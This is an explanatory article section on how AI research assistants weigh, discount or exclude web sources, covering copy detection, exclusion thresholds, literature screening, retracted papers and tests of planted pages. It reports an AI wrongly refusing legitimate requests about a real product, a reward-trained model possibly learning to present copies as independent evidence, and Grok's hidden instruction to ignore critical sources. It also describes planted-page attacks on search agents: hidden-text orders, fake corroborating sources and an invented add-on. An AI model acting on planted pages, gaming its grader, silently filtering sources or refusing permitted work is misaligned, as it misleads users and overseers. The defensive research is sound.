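These are older models, and the two smaller ones, Llama and phi4, were the most easily swayed by copies. The note should have brought each model back to about its figure for one report. It made no clear difference to Llama or phi4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including true ones in a parallel test. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer "Unsure", it gave that answer for every claim with the note, which is much better than calling them false. A model can therefore wrongly exclude a source if it treats a warning about copies as a reason to disbelieve the original report.

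The two studies' findings differ on one point. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition from a single source swayed every model, including Llama 3.2 3B, but Metales and colleagues found that the same model accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. The model had to choose between rival facts in one study and judge a single claim in the other, so the effect of repetition may depend heavily on the task.

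### Finding copies through shared errors

Bara's two reports have only one claim in common. When two sources both answer many questions, their mistakes can show whether one copied the other. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) used this idea in truth discovery, the task of working out which of several conflicting answers is true without knowing in advance which sources are reliable. Its example has five sources that list where five computer scientists work.

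| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
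| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, with some changes. A majority vote counts these three as separate sources, so it gives the wrong answer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy.

Shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two careful sources will often agree because both are right, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. In a test on real data, Dong and colleagues started by assuming that each source is wrong 20% of the time, that there are 100 equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its entries.

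| What two sources do on one question | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same true answer | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Give the same false answer | 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 100 = 0.0004 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.16 | about 400 |
| Give different answers | 1 − 0.64 − 0.0004 = 0.3596 | 0.2 × 0.3596 ≈ 0.072 | 0.2 |

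One shared error is as strong a sign of copying as about 33 shared correct claims. It is a weaker sign if many sites make the same error, such as still listing someone's former employer. Dong and colleagues allow for this in an extension of their method.

The difficulty is that spotting shared errors requires knowing which answers are false, and working that out requires knowing who copied. The algorithm gets around this by starting with rough guesses and repeating four steps until the results settle:

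1. Estimate the probability that each pair of sources is connected by copying.
2. Give probable copiers a smaller vote. With a copy rate of 80%, a source that certainly copies one other source gets 0.2 of a vote, and one that copies two gets 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
3. Add up the votes for each answer, giving more weight to sources that seem more accurate, and choose the answer with the most support.
4. Re-estimate each source's accuracy from how probable its answers now look.

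Discounting copies corrects the answers for Dewitt and Halevy even without the accuracy weights. BEA still wins for Carey, because its three sources together have 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 votes and UC Irvine has one. Adding the accuracy weights corrects the answer for Carey too. By the eleventh round, the algorithm estimates source 1's accuracy at 97% and source 5's at 21%, and UC Irvine has won.

Dong and colleagues then tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookshops, checking the results against the covers of 100 books. Simple voting got 71% of the lists right. Considering accuracy alone raised this to 79%, considering copying alone to 83%, and considering both to 87%. Giving partial credit for similar lists brought it to 89%.

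In one simulation with many copiers, a method that considered sources' accuracy but ignored copying did worse than simple voting, because copiers agree with each other and so appear accurate. An assistant that judges a site's track record by how often it agrees with other sites could make the same mistake. Sources that are often copied are not necessarily accurate either. A simple vote among only the ten most-copied bookshops got just 58% of the lists right.

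Sources that collude carefully could make the method accept a false answer. In another simulation, four colluding sources were enough to do this against 25 others. One of the four was right about everything else, and the other three copied 80% of their remaining entries from it and filled in the rest at random. Getting five false answers accepted this way took more than 700 colluding sources.

Ten web pages rarely share enough claims for a research assistant to run the full algorithm, but the assistant can still look for shared mistakes. If pages 4 to 7 all gave the same wrong Latin name for the plant, that would be strong evidence of copying, while agreement on the right name would be very little evidence of it.

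Comparing the wording of pages catches only the simplest copies. The text-matching program that Metales and colleagues used linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded. They did better by comparing names, dates, numbers and quotations, since independent reporting usually adds new ones. A later article counted as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details were new. This caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught just 17% of ordinary news articles that shared a source, because journalists tend to add details of their own. Several news stories based on one press release could easily pass as independent.

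Even imperfect detection of copied articles helps if the assistant then shows its model only one article from each group of copies. Metales and colleagues tested this filter with phi4, using 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. Without the filter, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the articles were copies, 14% when they were rewrites and 34% when the rewriter had also invented new details. It also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims. The filter can't help when separate outlets agree to publish the same lie without copying each other's text.

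### Grading answers for independence

Developers could also train assistants to check evidence roots themselves. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, built a test that grades an answer against all the pages the assistant retrieved. It has six layers:

1. A main claim cites a real page on the right topic.
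2. At least two cited pages support the claim.
3. Those pages have at least two evidence roots.
4. If the retrieved pages conflict on the claim, the answer acknowledges it.
5. If the pages agree, the answer doesn't exaggerate or understate what they show. If they conflict, it explains which source takes which position.
6. If the pages conflict, the answer weighs them sensibly by authority, date and consistency.

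The grade is the number of the first layer the answer fails, or 7 if it passes every layer that applies. For the third layer, reposts, paraphrases and pages drawn from the same dataset count as one root. Two reporters who each interviewed witnesses to the same event count as two roots. A page that only summarises other coverage adds no root.

Zhao and colleagues first applied the test to 256 runs of Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. Yuanbao's own checker had already marked all 256 final answers as correct, but 85 of them (33.2%) cited several pages that shared one evidence root. Another 32 ignored a conflict between sources, and 23 had no valid citation. Only 85 passed every layer of the test. The runs were mainly in Chinese and came from one service, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

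The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as a reward model, which scores another model's answers during that model's training. They tested it on 1,160 graded examples built from real questions and retrieved pages, with rewritten answers and some inserted pages to cover rare kinds of failure. Training raised the share of examples it graded correctly from 38.3% to 83.9%.

They then used this reward model to train Qwen3-8B to write better answers from fixed sets of pages. The average grade on 512 questions rose from 2.83 to 4.19. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did the final grading, so the gain doesn't just reflect higher scores from the reward model.

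| Grade | First failure | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | Only one supporting source | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | Several pages, one evidence root | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | Missed a conflict | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | Misstated the agreement or didn't say who disagreed | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | Weighed a conflict badly | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | None | 25 | 50 |

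Most of the improvement came from citing more pages. The number of answers graded 1 or 2 fell from 228 to 24, while the number showing false corroboration rose from 123 to 172. Among answers graded 3 or higher, the average rose only from 4.16 to 4.34. If training had moved answers past the first two layers without changing the mix of grades above that, the overall average would have reached about 4.02, accounting for 87% of the total gain. There was some progress on independence, as the failure rate among answers that reached the third layer fell from 43% before training to 35% afterwards.

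Part of the gain may also come from inflated grades. The model couldn't search for new pages, so when all its supporting pages traced back to one original source, no honest answer could score above 3. A higher grade on such a question would mean the grader had made a mistake or the model had learned to present copies as separate evidence. Zhao and colleagues describe a check that would separate these questions from the rest, but they don't report its results. They also didn't measure whether the trained model's answers became more accurate.

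The second layer is a poor fit for some claims. A current notice from the regulator is enough by itself to establish whether any seller has approval to market the herbal extract for high blood pressure. An answer that cited only that notice would get a grade of 2, so training on these grades would encourage a model to add a weaker page. A second source would be far more useful for the claim that the extract lowers blood pressure, as long as it reported a new trial and not the first one again.

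## Deciding whether to discount or exclude a source

Adding a weaker page should do no harm if the assistant weights it correctly. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this in 1967, and his proof is the best argument for discounting a doubtful source rather than excluding it.

### Good's argument for using all the evidence

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. A racehorse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding it, and another given everything known about the race. Ayer asked why a gambler should prefer the probability based on more evidence, since each is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of Good's answer in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

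The proof compares choosing an action now with looking at some free evidence first:

- value of choosing now = the highest average value that any single action has across all the possible findings
- value of looking first = the average, across all the possible findings, of the value of the best action for each finding

Someone who looks before choosing can still ignore what they find, so on average they can't do worse than if they hadn't looked. They do better if at least one finding would change their choice.

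Suppose an assistant has to decide whether to recommend the herbal extract, which has a 0.4 probability of working. All the figures for the extract are invented. A recommendation is worth 10 if the extract works and −10 if it doesn't, and making no recommendation is worth 0. Without more evidence, recommending the extract is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 on average, so the assistant doesn't recommend it.

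Now suppose the assistant can read a trial that would come out positive with a probability of 0.8 if the extract works and 0.2 if it doesn't. It recommends the extract only after a positive result:

value = 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.

The manufacturer, by contrast, would issue its press release with a probability of 0.9 whether or not the extract works. An assistant that knows this reads the release, changes nothing and stays at 0. But an assistant that trusts the release as much as the trial will recommend the extract whenever it finds one:

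value = 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = −1.8.

The release does harm only because the assistant gives it the wrong weight.

Good's argument also covers evidence that someone already has but hasn't looked at, because looking at it is an observation. He thought this justified using such evidence "provided that the cost is negligible". For a research assistant, that evidence would be every unopened page in the candidate pool.

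### Reasons to exclude a source anyway

Reading does take time and money, and a model can only take in so much text at once. Wheeler describes the traditional view that apparent exceptions to Good's principle involve a hidden cost of learning. An assistant can reasonably skip a page that is very unlikely to change the answer, such as the fourth rewording of one press release.

The assistant also may not know how much weight a source deserves. It doesn't always have to exclude the source in that case, because it can average over the possibilities, as in the earlier calculation for pages that might be copies. But if it has almost no evidence about the source, its estimate may be so far off that including the source does more harm than good.

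Good's proof also assumes that looking at the evidence doesn't change the situation. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the example of a reader who would enjoy a crime novel less after learning who the villain is. In another example, someone decides which of two boxes to put money in by predicting whether the player will look out of the window for free information. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that extra information can lower expected value in strategic settings like this. Web publishers can also adapt to how assistants read. If every page counts a little, a marketer has a reason to publish a thousand of them, which assistants can remove by giving such pages no influence.

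The most practical reason to exclude a source is that models are often influenced by text they have been told to distrust. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to the anonymous forum 4chan. They labelled each document with its supposed source and told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often three models used the 4chan-style document anyway or otherwise failed to give the right answer.

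| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question when only the 4chan document has an answer | 99.5% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| Answer when a Britannica document contradicts it | 10.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Write a summary with both documents available | 19.7% | 6.7% | 40.7% |

The models could distinguish better sources from worse ones, and they mostly chose the better one when two sources disagreed. They did much worse when the bad source was the only one with an answer. In one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" from a piece of fan fiction in the summary.

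These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better, though *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in two small recent models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. The researchers added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)", and measured how much it changed the log-odds of that answer (the logarithm of its odds). The dog's hint raised the log-odds by at least 2 on average, enough to raise an answer's probability from 25% to about 71%. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised them by about 0.44 (from 25% to 34%). When they put hints inside a mock web page and added a warning not to trust it, the effect shrank but remained well above zero.

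If a page should have no influence, the safest approach is to keep its text away from the model that writes the answer. A separate model can read the page first and pass on only what is usable.

### A threshold for excluding a page

Let p be the probability that a page is unsound as a source for a particular claim. If the assistant keeps the page and it is unsound, the loss from false trust is F. If the assistant excludes the page and it is sound, the loss from omission is O. The other two outcomes cost nothing, so:

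- expected loss from keeping the page = p × F
- expected loss from excluding it = (1 − p) × O

The assistant should exclude the page when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × O, which rearranges to

p > O ÷ (F + O).

If false trust is four times as bad as omission, F is 4, O is 1 and the threshold is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. A page with a 0.3 probability of being unsound then has an expected loss of 1.2 if kept and 0.7 if excluded, so the assistant should exclude it.

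For someone searching for rare side effects, missing a real warning may be four times as bad as following up a false one. This reverses the losses, so the threshold is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The same page has an expected loss of 0.3 if kept and 2.8 if excluded, so the assistant should keep it.

The assistant can also discount the page. Suppose again that F is 4 and O is 1. Suppose also that discounting reduces the loss to 1 if the page is unsound, but causes a loss of 0.2 if it is sound, because the answer gives it too little weight. Discounting is then the best choice when p is between about 0.06 and 0.44. The assistant can now keep pages with a p of 0.3 or 0.4, which the simple rule would have excluded.

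Discounting only works if the model actually gives the page less weight. If a discounted page still causes a loss of 3 when it is unsound, discounting is best only between about 0.17 and 0.21. A model that is easily swayed should therefore exclude more sources than one that can read a doubtful claim and give it little weight.

### Applying it to three of the pages

The table applies the simple rule to three of the ten pages about the herbal extract.

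| Page | Question | Probability it is unsound | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum thread | Does the extract lower blood pressure? | 0.5 | 0.2 | Exclude |
| Forum thread | Might it cause dizziness or fainting? | 0.5 | 0.8 | Keep |
| AI-written page | Does the extract lower blood pressure? | 0.4 | 0.2 | Exclude |
| Retracted trial | Does the extract lower blood pressure? | 0.95 | 0.2 | Exclude |
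| Retracted trial | Might it cause dizziness or fainting? | 0.95 | 0.8 | Exclude |

The forum thread shows why an assistant should judge a page separately for each question. An assistant that keeps the thread mentions the posts as unconfirmed reports, without accepting that the extract causes fainting.

The case for excluding the AI-written page is stronger than it looks from the table, because the page has no references or evidence of its own and leaving it out loses little. If O is only 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.1 ÷ 4.1, or about 0.02. But if the page named a side effect that no other page mentioned, the assistant could use that as a lead to check.

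The retracted trial fails both tests, but the reason for a retraction matters. If a journal retracted a paper only because it had printed it twice by mistake, the results may be fine. The retracted trial would be a good source if the user asked why shops promise such a large fall in blood pressure, because the assistant would need it only to show that a since-retracted paper had reported one.

### Blocklists, numerical weights and warnings

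The advantage of a blocklist is that a model can't be swayed by text it never receives, but a blocklist treats every page on a site the same way. Suppose 30 of a site's 100 pages are unsound, and the loss is 4 for each unsound page trusted and 1 for each sound page omitted. Keeping the whole site gives a loss of 30 × 4 = 120, and blocking it gives a loss of 70 × 1 = 70. But if the assistant checks each page, catches 25 of the 30 unsound ones and wrongly drops 10 of the 70 sound ones, the loss is 5 × 4 + 10 × 1 = 30. Blocklists are best kept for sites that are almost never useful for any question, such as scams and sites that impersonate news outlets.

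Numerical weights are more flexible, but models don't respond to them consistently. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a source that always supported a wrong answer and described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table shows how often the models accepted the wrong answer.

| Model | Described as 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
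| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma responded strongly to the number, while GPT and Qwen hardly responded. Following a source described as 90% reliable isn't necessarily a mistake, so these figures don't show which model did best.

Guo and colleagues compared their two models with the correct calculation. On a question with four options, suppose a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random. Its hint should change the log-odds of the answer it names by

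log(3r ÷ (1 − r)).

The shift should be zero when r is 25%, because the source is then no better than chance, and negative below that. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but the increase was only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models moved towards the hinted answer even when the prompt described the source as never right.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models were especially influenced by false claims presented as the official output of a lookup tool. Web pages reach an assistant in much the same way. A developer who wants to use exact weights would be safer having the model extract each source's finding and ordinary code combine the findings.

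Keeping a source with a warning is most useful when the user might come across it elsewhere or when the source raises a serious possibility. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay describes asking several academic search tools a question based on a well-known retracted paper. Some of them flagged the retraction and put the study in context. A user who had already seen the paper would learn more from those answers than from one that left the paper out. But a warning can also make a model too suspicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rejected true claims after a note that several reports shared one source.

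### How models handle conflicting sources

On a contested question, excluding a single page can reverse a model's answer. For their MILLSTONE benchmark, Triedman and Shmatikov collected 107 American debates and about 1,000 arguments from a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. They asked each question in neutral terms and gave the model no arguments, arguments for only one side, or arguments for both sides, split evenly or three to one.

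When given no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It always supported taking them down after seeing only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97.2% of the time after seeing only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B always took a negative view of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, when it saw only arguments against it. Adding one argument in favour cut the share of negative responses to 6.7%. In eight of the nine models, a single dissenting argument shifted the stance on at least one issue by more than 50%.

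The researchers also scored each model's open-mindedness from 0 to 100, based on how often and how far arguments reversed its usual stance. On the ten most divisive issues, the scores ranged from 5.67 for Grok 3 mini to 10.58 for Grok 3. Arguments could affect whether a model answered, too. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of trials without arguments, but it stopped declining when given any arguments, even balanced ones.

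Many of these debates have no factually correct answer, so a change of stance isn't necessarily an error. But the results still matter for exclusion, because omitting a page loses much more when it is the only one on its side of the debate. An assistant should be especially careful before excluding such a page.

Factual conflicts pose a different problem, because sometimes the evidence isn't good enough to support any answer. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, in *From Evidence to Judgment*, tested four open models on 736 questions with retrieved documents. For 128 of these, the right response was to refuse because the documents were insufficient. The researchers then trained the models to work in three steps:

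1. Label each document as supporting an answer, partially supporting it or irrelevant.
2. Decide whether the documents agree, complement each other, express conflicting opinions, or include outdated information or misinformation.
3. Write an answer with citations, or refuse.

The refusal score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of necessary refusals a model made with the share of its refusals that were necessary. Untrained models scored at most 0.429, and trained models scored at least 0.826. Prompting alone worked less well than training. Three of the models refused none of the 128 questions when prompted to take notes on each document, and between 32 and 85 when shown worked examples.

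The label "partially supporting" lets an assistant discount a document without excluding it. According to Mishra and colleagues, labelling documents only as useful or useless makes a model refuse to answer whenever no single document settles the question. How the assistant should treat conflicting documents also depends on why they conflict. Misinformation is a reason to exclude a document, but when experts hold different opinions, the assistant should usually report both.

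Training made the models better at detecting when the evidence was insufficient, but not reliably better at choosing which document to rely on. They reached the correct answer more often in only seven of 12 comparisons. All four were fairly small, older models.

### Relevant studies that AI screening misses

An assistant's wrongful exclusions are usually hard to count because nobody has a complete list of what it should have kept. Systematic reviews, which try to find and combine all the research on a question, are an exception. Reviewers begin by screening titles and abstracts against written criteria, so researchers can compare a model's decisions with the reviewers' and calculate its sensitivity, the share of relevant studies that it keeps.

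Language models vary widely in how many relevant studies they keep when screening papers for reviews. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% of the relevant studies in each of five reviews, while Qwen 2.5 kept between 77% and 89%. In *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews*, GPT-4o kept 85% of relevant papers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 94%, but GPT-4o correctly excluded 97% of irrelevant papers, compared with Claude's 80%. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Llama 3.3 kept 67.5% of relevant studies and Llama 4 Scout kept 80%. The reviewers concluded that neither model should exclude papers without human review.

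*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) uses the term "lost evidence" for the share of relevant studies that a model misses. It looked at 54 sets of screening decisions across three reviews and found that 46 missed more than half of the relevant studies.

Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) compared eight newer models with seven older ones on a measure where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The average score rose only from 0.347 to 0.365, and scores depended more on the review than on the model screening it.

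The exclusion rule also works here if p is the probability that a paper is irrelevant. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* argues for putting sensitivity first, because wrongly excluding a paper can distort the review, while wrongly keeping one mainly wastes a reviewer's time. Huotala and colleagues cite an estimate that people screen a paper in about 89 seconds, or about 40 papers an hour. If a team would spend an extra hour screening to save one relevant study, omitting a relevant study is 40 times as bad as including an irrelevant one. The model should then exclude a paper only if p is above 40 ÷ 41, or about 0.98.

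To find out which studies models miss, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, examined disagreements between models and researchers in six software engineering reviews. In 49 cases, a model excluded a paper that the researchers had included. The most common reasons were:

- The model drew the wrong conclusion about a paper's topic (14 cases).
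- It interpreted a key term too narrowly (12 cases). One model didn't count security audits or user experience design as software development tasks, and another didn't count Volvo Trucks as part of the software industry.
- The abstract left out information that the model needed (10 cases). For example, a paper on estimating software costs didn't mention expert judgement in its abstract. The researchers kept it in case the full text did, but the model dropped it.

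The researchers weren't always right either. Mäntylä and colleagues put five of the disagreements down to human error.

A research assistant is likely to make similar mistakes, since it often chooses pages from snippets shorter than an abstract. It could miss the trial of the herbal extract if the snippet gave only the plant's Latin name. One safeguard is to exclude a page only when several models classify it as irrelevant, but this can leave too many irrelevant pages. In one of the six reviews, keeping every paper selected by either of two models would have left 228 papers, whereas the researcher had kept 33. Most of the excess came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which treated almost any mention of industry as a sign that the study took place in the software industry.

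### Retracted papers in AI answers

Retracted papers should be much easier to exclude, because an assistant can look up their status, but many assistants don't do this reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) gave nine free AI tools five tasks for each of 15 retracted papers, including writing an overview of the topic, summarising the paper and saying whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight of the papers. Three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't do so for any. When asked for an overview or a list of relevant articles, each tool included between two and eight of the 15 papers without a warning.

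Other tests also found large differences between tools. *AI misuse of retracted literature*, the stem-cell study mentioned earlier, found that ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted papers in 74 of 93 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. MIT Technology Review used 21 retracted papers to test research tools in June 2025. According to an excerpt on beSpacific, Elicit referred to five of them, Perplexity to 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA to 17.

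A model can't rely on its training as a substitute for looking up a paper's retraction status. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 well-known retracted papers. Depending on the model, they wrongly said that 82% to 88% of these papers had not been retracted. They rarely made the opposite mistake, wrongly calling only 55 of 34,070 sound papers retracted when given the full text.

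That opposite mistake becomes much more common when an author has a bad reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes how Konradin Metze and colleagues tested 21 chatbots on a list of papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, and by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the other authors' papers. An assistant can reasonably be more cautious about Boldt's remaining work, but it should not report a retraction that hasn't happened. If it used the chatbots' labels to exclude papers, it would lose some unretracted papers and still include most of the retracted ones.

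### Excluding sources because of what they conclude

The reasons given so far for excluding a source concern its reliability or relevance. A filter can also remove sources because of their conclusions, which is much more dangerous.

When users asked xAI's Grok in February 2025 who spread the most misinformation on X, its displayed reasoning referred to an instruction to ignore all sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk controlled both xAI and X. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction was real. He said an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture had added it without asking, believing it would help, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out.

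Even if that explanation is accurate, one employee was able to change which sources Grok could use for every user without anyone checking. The instruction also made the remaining evidence worthless on this question. If Grok ignores every source that makes the accusation, it will find no accusation whether the claim is true or false, so that result has a likelihood ratio of 1 by the earlier method. Users discovered the instruction only because Grok displayed its reasoning, and an exclusion record would have made it easier to spot.

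Facebook made a similar choice in 2021 when moderating posts on its platform. In February, after consulting the WHO and other health bodies, it added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to the list of false claims it would remove. In May, 18 scientists argued in *Science* that accidental release from a laboratory and natural spread from animals were both still viable explanations. Later that month, President Joe Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to step up their investigation into the virus's origin. Facebook stopped removing the claim the same day, citing the ongoing investigations and advice from public health experts.

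Facebook's mistake was to treat an open question as settled. Its reversal didn't mean the virus was man-made. The origin is still disputed, and a natural virus could also have escaped from a laboratory. A page that discusses a claim can be sound even if the claim is probably false, for example if the page accurately describes the evidence on each side. An assistant should therefore judge such pages individually and revisit its exclusions when the evidence changes. If a developer had copied Facebook's rules into a blocklist in February, it would still have been removing those pages in June unless somebody had updated it.

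## When false pages pass the filter

An out-of-date blocklist excludes pages worth considering. The opposite error, trusting a false page, is easier to measure because researchers can write a false page themselves and see whether an assistant repeats it. A planted page is one that somebody publishes, or inserts into search results during a test, so that an assistant will repeat its false claim. In these tests, the share of attempts in which assistants repeated the claim has ranged from zero to more than three quarters, depending on the model, the topic and how many pages agree.

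### One false article at the top of the results

For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small invented internets with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The laws, companies and studies in them were fictional, so models couldn't answer from memory. Each search returned ten titles with snippets and site names, and a model had to open an article to read it. The model could take up to 100 rounds of searching and reading.

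Six models answered 587 questions ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with one false article at the top of the first search. The accurate articles still appeared just below it. For example, one question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles gave the right figure, $2.5 million, and the false one gave $8.7 million.

| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false article on top |
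|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

GPT-5 made only slightly more tool calls when the sources conflicted, averaging 6.61 per question compared with 6.45 before. On the penalty question, GPT-4o opened the false article, stopped searching and gave the wrong figure with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 opened five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

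People did much better than the models with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one of the four worlds, they got 98% right with ordinary results and 93% with the false article on top. The sample is small, but it shows that ordinary cross-checking was enough to answer the questions. The instructions probably don't explain the gap, because the researchers told both groups that some articles might be false.

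All six models came from OpenAI and date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages don't describe current products. The two smallest, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right even with ordinary results, which suggests the task was hard for reasons unrelated to deception. Shah and Ozgur also put the false article only in first place, so their results can't show how much of the damage came from its position rather than its presence.

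### Planted recommendations

Newer models vary widely in how often planted pages sway their answers. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, used a system called SearchGEO to test 13 of them on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with real Google results and six times with planted pages replacing one or three of the ten results, for a total of 308 cases per model. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the product or service that the planted pages promoted.

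Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did so, GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of the attacks, and Gemini-3-Flash did in 31.4%. Cheaper models often did worse than more expensive models from the same developer. For example, the rate was 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 20.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Chen and colleagues warn that users who choose a cheaper model may be getting a less safe one without knowing it.

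The type of deception also mattered.

| What the planted material did | Average success, 13 models | Success on Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the model orders in hidden text | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Presented false evidence in hidden text | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Put the claim in a snippet but not on the page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Posed as one authoritative source | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Posed as three sources that agreed independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
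| Posed as an authority and two sources citing it | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Most of these models have evidently learned not to follow instructions on a web page, but many still accept false evidence from one. The last row shows false corroboration, since all three pages trace back to one fake authority. On average, this worked better than three pages with no visible connection.

These rates leave out answers that the planted pages influenced without getting a recommendation. Chen and colleagues scored how far each answer moved towards the attacker's goal, from 0 to 1. In 15.0% of the failed attacks that used an authority and two sources citing it, the answer still moved by at least 0.3.

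In a further experiment on Gemini-3-Flash, the researchers varied the number of planted sources that seemed to agree independently. One source succeeded 39% of the time, two 55% and three 77%. Repeating a single authoritative-looking source made little difference. A company that rewrote its press release for a shop, a blog and a news site would therefore gain more than one that posted the same page three times.

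More searching didn't reliably protect a model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 searches per case, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.3 and GPT-5.4-mini 1.4. Sonnet often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and based its answers on the others. GPT-5.4-mini seems to have relied mainly on its training data, which works only for subjects the data covers.

### The resistant model that rejected a real product

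A side test showed the weakness in each of those two approaches. The user wanted an add-on for OpenClaw, a real open-source AI assistant, to handle a high-stakes task such as payroll or trading. With no planted pages in the results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate in eight of ten cases and gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer in all ten.

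When Chen and colleagues planted three pages promoting an add-on that didn't exist, Sonnet refused all ten requests. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the add-on every time and gave the command to install it. Across 18 similar cases covering OpenClaw and two other products, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 invented add-ons and the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16. At least one of these two models had almost never fallen for a planted page in the main test.

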